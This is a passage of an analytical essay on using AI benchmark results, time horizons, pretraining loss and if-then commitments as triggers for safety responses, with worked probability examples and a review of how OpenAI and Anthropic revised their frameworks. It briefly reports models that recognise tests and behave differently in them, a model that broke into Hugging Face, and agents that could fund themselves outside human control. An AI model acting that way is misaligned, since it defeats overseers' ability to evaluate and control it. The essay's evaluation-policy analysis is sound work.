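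Scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because newer models tend to have more computing power and better training, so almost any two scores will rise over the same years. Developers also work on many popular benchmarks at once. Comparing models of the same age gives stronger evidence, and among these models the link between doing well on one test and doing well on the rest is less consistent. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 passed all six of Anthropic's automated tests in computational biology, but the plans it helped people write still had serious errors.

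The index also doesn't directly measure how well models do any particular job. The two models that topped it in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both fell short of the employee standard in Hong's test of real work. The index needs new benchmarks as much as METR needs new tasks, because if models got nearly full marks on every test in it, the formula could no longer measure their ability.

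### Open problems, money and research efficiency

Mathematics has a large supply of unsolved problems, which have no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems uses them, while First Proof relies on unpublished solutions. However, each problem works only once, because later models may have read the solution after it is published. Testers therefore need to give each new batch to several models at the same time. A batch can also saturate immediately. The best system in First Proof's October round solved nine out of ten problems.

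The number of solved problems is a poor measure of how fast models are improving because problems differ so much. Ten solutions in a month might mean that a model has become much better, or that ten of the problems needed the same trick. A solved problem used as a trigger is good evidence that a model can do original mathematics, but many steps separate that ability from a hazard.

Money may be a better unit because a dollar of profit represents the same amount whether a weak or a strong model earns it. Profit can still have a practical ceiling, as in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, where the customers of one simulated machine will buy only so many drinks and snacks in a year. Real markets have a much higher ceiling. An agent that regularly earned more than it cost to run could pay for its own computing, which would seriously concern anyone worried about AI operating outside human control. The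 businesses that lost money in November were far from that point, so a trigger set at "makes a profit without human help" would still have been informative.

The measure closest to a specific hazard is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compares AI with human researchers on eight open-ended AI research tasks. People and models choose the experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing for its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

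TasteVal has an obvious threshold, because a ratio of 1 means the model matches the best human attempt. Extrapolating back from 2.3 at that rate of doubling puts parity about three and a half months before Opus 5.5. Choosing good experiments is also one of the skills AI would need to speed up its own development. But TasteVal has only eight tasks, and choosing experiments is only part of a researcher's job. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

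### Pretraining loss

Companies first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. For each token, the loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the overall loss is the average across tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

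A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, can be computed on any new text, so the test can't run out of questions. Loss does have a floor, since nobody could predict every word of a text, but models can keep approaching that floor without reaching a perfect score.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share and published OpenAI's record for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to that record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A perplexity of 4 would fall to 3.91 in a year at the old rate and to 3.42 at the new one.

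AI's help with research could explain the bend, but gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once. The jump would then come from catching up, and the faster rate might not last. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its text sample is small.

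A bigger problem is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. The loss of OpenAI's models changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone watching only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models and o3's result on ARC-AGI. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

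The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke its trend but the ECI did not. To explain this, METR hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Pachocki wants developers to agree limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This makes loss useful as a trigger, because a developer can measure it before it has a finished model to test. But a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement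 learning instead, which has safety problems of its own. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so a loss of 0.5 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.5 at another.

### Do the numbers have natural units?

Most benchmark scores can't show that a model is halfway to a goal or that progress has doubled in speed, because a score depends on how many tasks of each difficulty the test's makers happened to include. Many claims about AI progress nevertheless treat scores like measurements of length.

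Suppose a model that could solve only easy tasks learns to solve medium ones too. Its score could rise by very different amounts on two hypothetical tests of 100 tasks each.

| | Easy, medium and hard tasks | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 10, 80, 10 | 10% | 90% |
| Second test | 45, 10, 45 | 45% | 55% |

The model seems to have made almost all the possible progress on the first test and very little on the second. Both scores are correct, but a planner can't tell from either one how far the model has come or how far it has to go.

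Combining tests doesn't fully solve this. The ECI's scale depends on which benchmarks people chose to build and on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. As with IQ, a ten-point gain at one level may not be as large an improvement as a ten-point gain at another. Loss is exactly defined, but equal drops in loss don't bring equal gains in ability. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's curve.

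The objection is much weaker for triggers based on a threshold than for triggers based on a rate of change. Stretching a scale changes the distances between models but not their order, so a trigger such as "above the level of model X" still works, while one such as "twice as fast as before" may not. For example, if a time horizon grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours at equal intervals, its growth is steady when measured in doublings but accelerating when measured in hours.

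Anthropic has a trigger of the second kind. Its threshold requires overall progress, observed or expected, to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution must be a plausible cause of the speedup (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra concluded from METR's assessment of the company that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

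The second condition is hard to check. A late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of comments, points out that OpenAI's models doubled their rate of improvement on the ECI in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore reflect the same change in training, made a year later. The result also depends on the test. Epoch AI found that progress on other measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but it found no acceleration on an index made from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

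### Choosing a threshold

A measure without a fixed ceiling has no level at which action is obviously needed, so someone has to choose a threshold and explain what becomes dangerous at that level.

| Measure | What limits it | Possible threshold | Link to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | supply of very long tasks | a month of human work | fairly close for software, hacking and AI research |
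| ECI | supply of harder benchmarks | above every model already tested for danger | indirect |
| Open problems | each works only once | a major result without human help | weak |
| Business profit | demand, in simulations | steady real profit without human help | moderate, for AI acting outside control |
| TasteVal | eight tasks | parity with the best expert | close, for faster AI research |
| Pretraining loss | ignores later training | below every model already tested for danger | indirect, but available early |

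The ECI and pretraining loss are best used to decide when to run more expensive tests. A new model that sets a record on either is more likely than its predecessors to have some ability nobody has checked for. That justifies paying for a trial or an outside review, but not reorganising an institute.

TasteVal and the time horizon can support larger decisions about AI research because their tasks resemble the work that would cause the concern. To assess that hazard, METR (2026) also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five difficult tasks chosen for the purpose, including a budget-limited contest to train a small language model quickly, and asked whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. None of these measures can replace a laboratory trial as a trigger for biological risk.

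Even a well-chosen threshold requires an estimate of how fast horizons are growing. Suppose a planner decides that a protection must be ready when models can do a month of human work, or 160 hours, and that it will take 18 months to build. If horizons double every 3.6 months, 18 months is five doublings, so the work should start when the horizon reaches five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached five hours in November 2025. But the planner would probably have used the older doubling time of seven months then, and set the trigger at 27 hours. On the faster trend, models passed 27 hours around June 2026, and a protection started then would be ready about nine months too late.

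## Should triggers and responses be fixed before the results arrive?

A threshold is useful only if the planner still accepts it after a model passes it. When GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, a sceptic could attribute the result to the harness, and an enthusiast could call it a turning point. People who decide what a score means after seeing it can usually interpret it to fit what they already believed. Writing down the trigger and the response in advance makes this harder, but it also creates problems.

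### Why people reinterpret results

Hindsight changes what people remember expecting. In 1975, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported an experiment in which students estimated how likely various outcomes of Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union were. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A planner who once thought a benchmark would last for years may likewise sincerely remember having expected it to saturate sooner, and conclude that there is nothing to learn from the result.

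Medical researchers guard against a related problem with preregistration: before a trial begins, they publish the main outcome they will measure, so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded US trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome. Other research practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

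Choosing which result counts after seeing the results weakens a benchmark trigger in the same way. The strong test in the earlier example saturated in 60% of the dangerous worlds and 10% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose there are four reasonable ways to run it, with independent results, and an alarmist reacts if any of them saturates. At least one will saturate in 97% of the dangerous worlds and 34% of the others, so the ratio falls to 2.8. A sceptic who waits for all four to saturate would miss the danger 87% of the time. Real results would be correlated, which would make both effects smaller, but a planner can avoid them entirely by naming one version beforehand.

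It is also inconsistent to find a test reassuring while models fail it and meaningless once they pass. A planner's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The strong test saturates in 20% of all worlds, so for a planner who starts at 20%:

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

Anyone who lowers their estimate to 10% because the test remains unsolved is committed to raising it to 60% if the test saturates. Only new information about the test, such as evidence of a leak, justifies changing that commitment later.

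### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay its work if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains it this way in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. In his example, a model crosses it if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent users from getting such advice, and must store it securely enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't keep the model.

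People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still accept the same commitment to have safeguards ready if it does. Those who think it will arrive soon can expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it never will should expect little expense beyond testing. A company can also use the commitment to plan, by estimating when the capability will arrive and working out when each safeguard must be ready.

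The tripwire is an ability, not a score, and measuring it directly would mean asking people to build a weapon. Developers therefore use substitutes, from harmless laboratory tasks down to exam questions. Since these are easier than the real task, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when the results show that the tripwire is near. A buffer makes safeguards less likely to come too late but produces more false alarms.

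### What made the commitments hard to keep

By 2025, up to 20 companies had promised to publish policies of this kind, according to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). Chris Painter, METR's policy director, advises companies that write them. He thinks the commitments lead companies to hire more safety and security staff, because executives see that a missing safeguard could delay the next model.

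He also describes several difficulties. Companies often ask which tests can stand in for each tripwire. Some AI developers have fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean taking the whole team off research. Few outside experts check whether a company's tests support its claims.

Hard tests also saturate quickly. METR spent months creating research tasks that take people eight hours, and models already performed about as well as people do in the first two hours. Painter suggested that some triggers might have to rely on other evidence, such as incident reports or how much a company uses AI in its own research.

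Competition may be the hardest problem. Painter thought it very likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a rival had crossed them. METR's early proposals included an escape clause for this situation. A developer could continue if stopping would make things worse, but it would have to tell the authorities that the risk was intolerably high and call for government intervention. Painter mainly wanted companies in this position to admit that they were no longer managing the risk adequately.

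### Triggers tied to benchmarks

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the SWE-bench benchmark as one of several tests for the Medium risk level of model autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI warned that the benchmark covered only a small part of that level and that models had probably seen some of the tasks.

The same announcement contains two reasons not to base a trigger on a score alone. GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2% when OpenAI replaced the original test with the checked version, so a trigger set at 30% would have fired although the model had not changed.

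*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk in April 2025. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, after its audit found faulty and leaked tasks. Losing this trigger probably mattered little, because the original framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium risk. A benchmark that triggered a halt in development would have been much harder to replace.

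The EU AI Act uses benchmarks more loosely. Akhtar and colleagues cite its Article 51 as an example of an important rule that relies on benchmarks. The article classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

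The Act names no particular benchmark or pass mark, so it can't end up tied to a saturated one. But developers can't know in advance which scores will count, and officials can decide what a result means after seeing it. The computing threshold is much clearer, since developers can estimate how much computing they will use before training begins. But it will cover fewer capable models if companies learn to build equally capable ones with less computing.

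### How two companies rewrote their rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks repeatedly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for most of the changes. The main accounts of OpenAI's changes are the company's own *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), Fortune (2025) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

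| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Replaced fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold | The most accurate tests change too often |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed release of high-risk models with safeguards, and possibly of critical-risk models if a rival had released a similar one | Sharper focus and clearer guidance (for the update as a whole) |
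| February 2026 | Anthropic | Made its commitment to pause depend on competitors | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Reworded its threshold for automated AI research | The threshold was hard to turn into something measurable |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Began to rewrite its framework | Models were reaching thresholds mostly written in 2023 |

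The first part of OpenAI's 2025 change was smaller than it looks, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model with high-risk abilities if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to medium. The clause about rivals was a bigger change, and close to what Painter had feared.

Anthropic's change went further. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2026 policy requires Anthropic to delay either if it clearly leads its competitors and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make that case and its own protections are weaker. If a careless rival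 is close behind, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that many outside observers still regard the change as a broken promise and that some concluded no company's safety commitments are worth anything.

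Softer goals can also get work done, so that conclusion is too strong. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, but Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself.

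Written thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for faster AI research, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, that model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the threshold also counts expected acceleration. After reviewing the confidential evidence, METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A more precise threshold would therefore not have settled the matter.

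### A rule that slowed a model down

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a commitment made in advance can affect what a company does. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule this out for Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

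OpenAI based its assessment of Astra on more than a benchmark score. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that leaks had inflated it and built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. The company released Astra two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

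The new precautions can't be credited entirely to the framework. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after another of its models broke into Hugging Face, and it might have tightened security after that incident without any written rule. The precautions were also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

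### A sample precommitment

Suppose a charity that funds AI safety work had adopted the following rule in April 2026, when the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%. The test doesn't directly measure any hazard, so the charity would be using its scores as a sign of how fast AI is improving.

| Part | Wording | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test version | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games for commercial models | Models had reached 99% on the easier public games by the end of July |
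| Harness | General software open to any customer and not tailored to the games | Astra scored 62.7% with one official harness and 99.9% with another |
| Budget | At most $25,000 for all the games | A $15,000 limit would have excluded Astra's adapter runs at medium effort or above |
| Evaluator | ARC Prize | A developer could choose the settings and publish only its best result |
| Threshold | 85% in one complete run | A team could rerun the games it did badly on and keep the better scores |
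| Response | Pay for a security review at once, and move a fifth of next year's grants to short-timeline work unless the board gives written reasons within 30 days | Everyone could agree that the result mattered and then do nothing |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | The rule could outlast the reasons for it, as ARC-AGI-4 is due by then |
| Revised tests | If the tasks or prompt change, test one older model on both versions before setting a new threshold | GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI cleaned up SWE-bench |

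The outcome would have depended on the harness. Astra's higher score came from the Provider Adapter and would have set off the trigger in September. If the charity had named the Standard harness, Astra would have fallen 22 points short of the threshold, and the charity would still have been waiting in December because the best score on that harness was 81.2%.

In April, the charity could not have named the Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize introduced later. It could only have described the kind of software it would accept, and people could disagree about whether the adapter fit that description. A critic could object, for example, that ARC Prize wrote the adapter specifically to run its own test. The rule should therefore also name someone to settle such disputes, preferably before that person sees any scores.

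### When following the rule is a mistake

If a company writes its own rule, tests its own models and can change the rule, it has many ways to avoid an unwelcome result. An outside evaluator and a public record of changes make this harder, but neither can force a company to keep a voluntary promise.

Rules can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model with a basic ability to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that this level of ability did not justify those safeguards. The original policy also required testing every three months, which led teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic said it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the delay had improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months.

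Committing to a review instead of an action avoids some of these mistakes. Anthropic did this in 2024 when it turned the self-copying threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches the checkpoint, the company tests it further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but the safeguards do not become compulsory.

Whether a review is better than acting immediately depends on how strong the trigger is. In the earlier calculation, acting costs C and prevents a loss of 4C if the hazard is real. Suppose a review gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the hazard is real.

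| Estimate after the trigger | Expected gain from acting at once | Expected gain from reviewing first |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (weak test) | −0.03C | 0.43C |
| 60% (strong test) | 1.40C | 1.40C |

After the weak test, a review that finds danger raises the estimate from 24% to 56%, and one that finds none lets the planner avoid a wasteful change. After the strong test, even a review that finds no danger leaves the estimate at 27%, above the 25% threshold. The planner would act either way, so the review only adds cost and delay.

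A review can also become an excuse for doing nothing, especially if the reviewers have a stake in the answer. OpenAI reduced this risk with Astra by tightening its controls as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, then gathering more evidence while the tighter controls were in force. Similarly, under the charity's rule, the security review starts immediately, and the grants move if the board misses its 30-day deadline.

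## Which properties make a benchmark result worth acting on?

The charity's rule would have moved money because of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that don't directly measure any hazard. A planner who wants a better trigger must decide which results deserve a response. Published criteria help with parts of that decision. Some concern the dangerous ability, and others concern the quality of the test.

### Choosing the capability before the test

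Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, sets five conditions for a capability that should trigger expensive protections:

- A model with the capability would, if widely available without special safeguards, add to the risks society already faces.
- Adequate safeguards may be difficult to build.
- Without them, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
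- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
- The capability might appear fairly soon.

The second condition exists because developers shouldn't wait for a tripwire before adopting a safeguard that requires few resources. They can adopt it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.

Karnofsky proposes six candidate capabilities. The two for chemical and biological weapons are guiding a non-expert through making one and helping a moderately resourced state programme develop far worse ones. The two for hacking are bringing such a state up to the level of the top intelligence services and finding valuable software flaws much faster. The other two are making professional persuasion far cheaper and automating or greatly speeding up AI research. He thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for hacking than for some of the others.

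Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task that is about as hard as making one. Simpler tests, such as a biology quiz, can then show that a model would fail the limit eval without anyone having to run it. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to check, so Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility of danger and put the safeguards in place.

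Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and he joined the company in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. In his 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he overestimated how much the world would learn about risk from capability tests, and that it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the next dangerous capabilities, because the policy would have required a pause if they had them. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for changing the policy. A trigger therefore needs a response that the organisation can carry out, and a tester who doesn't lose out if the result is positive.

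### What a score can show

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but still thinks they worked. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistical theory required researchers to lock the test data away, but they put it online and competed on it for years.

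The rankings were surprisingly reliable anyway. Models that did best on ImageNet, the main image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, also tended to do best on other data. Researchers even built a noisy data set as different from ImageNet as possible, trained the same kinds of model on it from scratch, and got the same ranking.

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites a new ImageNet test from 2019, on which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points while the order of the models hardly changed. Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass, which can guide people who are improving a model without certifying that the model is ready for use. Developers who misread a benchmark waste some training, but if a regulator relies on a bad certificate, people who had no say may get hurt.

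Hardt's finding is a problem for using saturation as a trigger, because a saturated benchmark no longer ranks the best models. It has lost its most reliable information, and only the level of the score is left. Historically, the benchmark results that changed plans were comparisons. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how a 1987 speech benchmark helped bring on a long decline in AI funding by showing that leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012, a neural network revived the field by clearly beating its rivals on ImageNet.

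With language models, even the rankings have become less reliable. Outsiders don't know how much a model was trained on similar tasks, so a worse model can rank higher because it was better prepared. On leaderboards that combine many tests, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models. AI judges can't replace human ones once the models being tested are at least as good as the AI judges. Hardt reports that even the best statistical correction for the AI judges' bias then helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers. If experts have marked 500 answers, any number of AI verdicts adds at most as much as another 500 expert-marked answers would.

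Testers can partly correct for unequal preparation by giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, benchmarks that had produced conflicting rankings ranked the models much more consistently. The method also gives safety planners some evidence of what a model could do after someone trained it for a purpose, but it works only for models that the testers can retrain.

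### How benchmarks mislead people who rely on them

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied an engineering method to benchmarks. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead a decision-maker, along with 196 countermeasures.

Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity from 0 to 1 and assumes that it will happen unless the benchmark's makers have taken steps against it. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like may tune their models to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. Restricting the number of runs cuts the likelihood of this failure by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8), so the benchmark earns 0.56 points. The team adds up the points in each of five categories and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100.

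| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Coverage | Consistency | Clarity to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (product safety) | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI-1, private puzzles | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 |

Most benchmarks scored worst on longevity, which measures protection against losing value over time. Only the first two in the table scored above 28. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to academic researchers publishing their data so that others can repeat the work.

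The scores involve a lot of judgement. When five members of the team scored the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 countermeasures. Some of the team also helped to create AILuminate, the top scorer. The team had started its list of countermeasures with problems found in AILuminate's predecessor, and acknowledges that this probably favours benchmarks it examined early. It has not shown that a high longevity score predicts slow saturation, since only seven benchmarks had suitable data.

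BenchRisk covers only whether a score reflects an ability, which is the first step in using a score to make a plan. A very reliable chess test could do well on BenchRisk and still give a planner no information about danger.

### Six properties of a useful trigger

The first four properties below make the likelihood ratio more extreme or easier to estimate, and the last two determine whether the planner can use the result.

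1. The result is rare unless the hazard is near. If safe models often produce it too, the ratio stays close to 1.
2. The test covers a necessary or sufficient step towards the hazard. A fail on a necessary step is strong evidence of safety, and a pass on a sufficient step is strong evidence of danger.
3. The result holds on unseen items and under an independent tester. Leaks and flattering self-reports produce high scores when the hazard is far off. Low scores need checking as well, because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
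4. The report of the result gives its cost and harness. Otherwise the planner can't tell whether an ordinary user could achieve the same thing.
5. The result arrives early enough for the planner to respond.
6. It points to a particular response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer that set no numerical thresholds because, in its view, current tests could not support a fixed set. The review recommends publishing the tests and thresholds in use anyway, as cautious estimates, so that outsiders can predict which result leads to which safeguard.

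A test's timing can matter more than its accuracy. In the earlier calculation, acting cost C and prevented a loss of 4C if the hazard was real. The planner initially put the chance of a real hazard at 20%, which was too low to justify acting. The value of a test is the chance that its result makes the planner act, multiplied by the expected net gain from acting on that result.

| Test | Chance of saturation if the hazard is near, and if not | Loss that acting can still prevent | Value of the test |
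|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, on time | 60%, 10% | 4C | 0.28C |
| Strong, late | 60%, 10% | 2C | 0.04C |
| Less specific, on time | 60%, 20% | 4C | 0.20C |
| Weak, on time | 90%, 70% | 4C | 0 |

The less specific test has a ratio of 3, half that of the strong test, but it is worth five times as much if the strong test's result comes late. The weak test is worth nothing for this decision because neither result would change what the planner does.

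### Where the properties conflict

Few tests can have all six properties. Realistic tests are slow, since people need weeks to learn laboratory work and experts need time to judge a long project. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests using judges who already assess human work, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the usual criteria. This avoids the need to invent a marking scheme, but the timing of results then depends on the contest's or journal's schedule.

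Early results tend to be less specific. Pretraining loss, for example, doesn't show whether a model will be better at virology or at poetry, so it is most useful as a signal to run a more specific test.

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to leak but also harder to check. McGregor and colleagues note that BetterBench, another scheme for rating benchmarks, gives higher ratings to benchmarks whose makers provide access to the test data, while BenchRisk counts that access as a risk to longevity. A planner who intends to act on the score should usually prefer a secret test, provided that an outside body holds the questions and can inspect the marking.

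Keeping questions secret also protects a benchmark less over time, because every published score reveals a little about them. Competitors made about 10,000 attempts on ARC's private puzzles over four years, and the organisers came to believe that entries had become too closely fitted to those puzzles.

### Five results compared

The virology column below assumes a near-perfect score, which no model has yet achieved on the hardest virology test. The last column assumes a trial that finds a large benefit from AI, which the 2025 trial did not.

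| Property | o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | SWE-bench Verified at 80% | Saturated virology test | Exhausted rule-out test | Randomised uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare unless the hazard is near | partly | no | no | no | yes |
| Necessary or sufficient step | no | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Unseen items, independent tester | yes | no | partly | rarely | yes |
| Cost and harness given | mostly | varies | varies | varies | yes |
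| Early enough | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly |
| Particular response | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| What it justifies | a new forecast | a slightly changed forecast | filters and a trial | a new test and cheap safeguards | costly safeguards |

o3's score was surprising, and an outside body measured it on hidden puzzles, so it was good evidence of fast progress but not of any particular hazard. McGregor and colleagues call it impressive but not revolutionary, because they put it at 53% after allowing for computing power. That figure matches the score of the o3 that OpenAI released later, which was a different model, so the adjustment is rough.

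A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified rates lowest because the tasks were public and models had memorised some of the fixes. Automating software work requires fixing small bugs, but models could do that long before they could do the rest of the work.

A model can score highly on a virology benchmark before the hazard is close. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. But beginners gained little from using such models in the laboratory. The score still shows which subject the filters should cover.

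A rule-out test is designed to measure a step necessary for causing harm, so a low score is reassuring. Once models saturate the test, it no longer provides that reassurance, but this loss justifies only measures whose burden is small compared with the possible harm.

The uplift trial comes closest to measuring the hazard, but its results arrive late. The 2025 trial also shows why preregistration matters. Hong and colleagues found that among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at the cell task, compared with 62.5% of those without it. A team that could choose its outcome after the trial could have reported this statistically significant difference as a clear benefit.

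### When weak results add up

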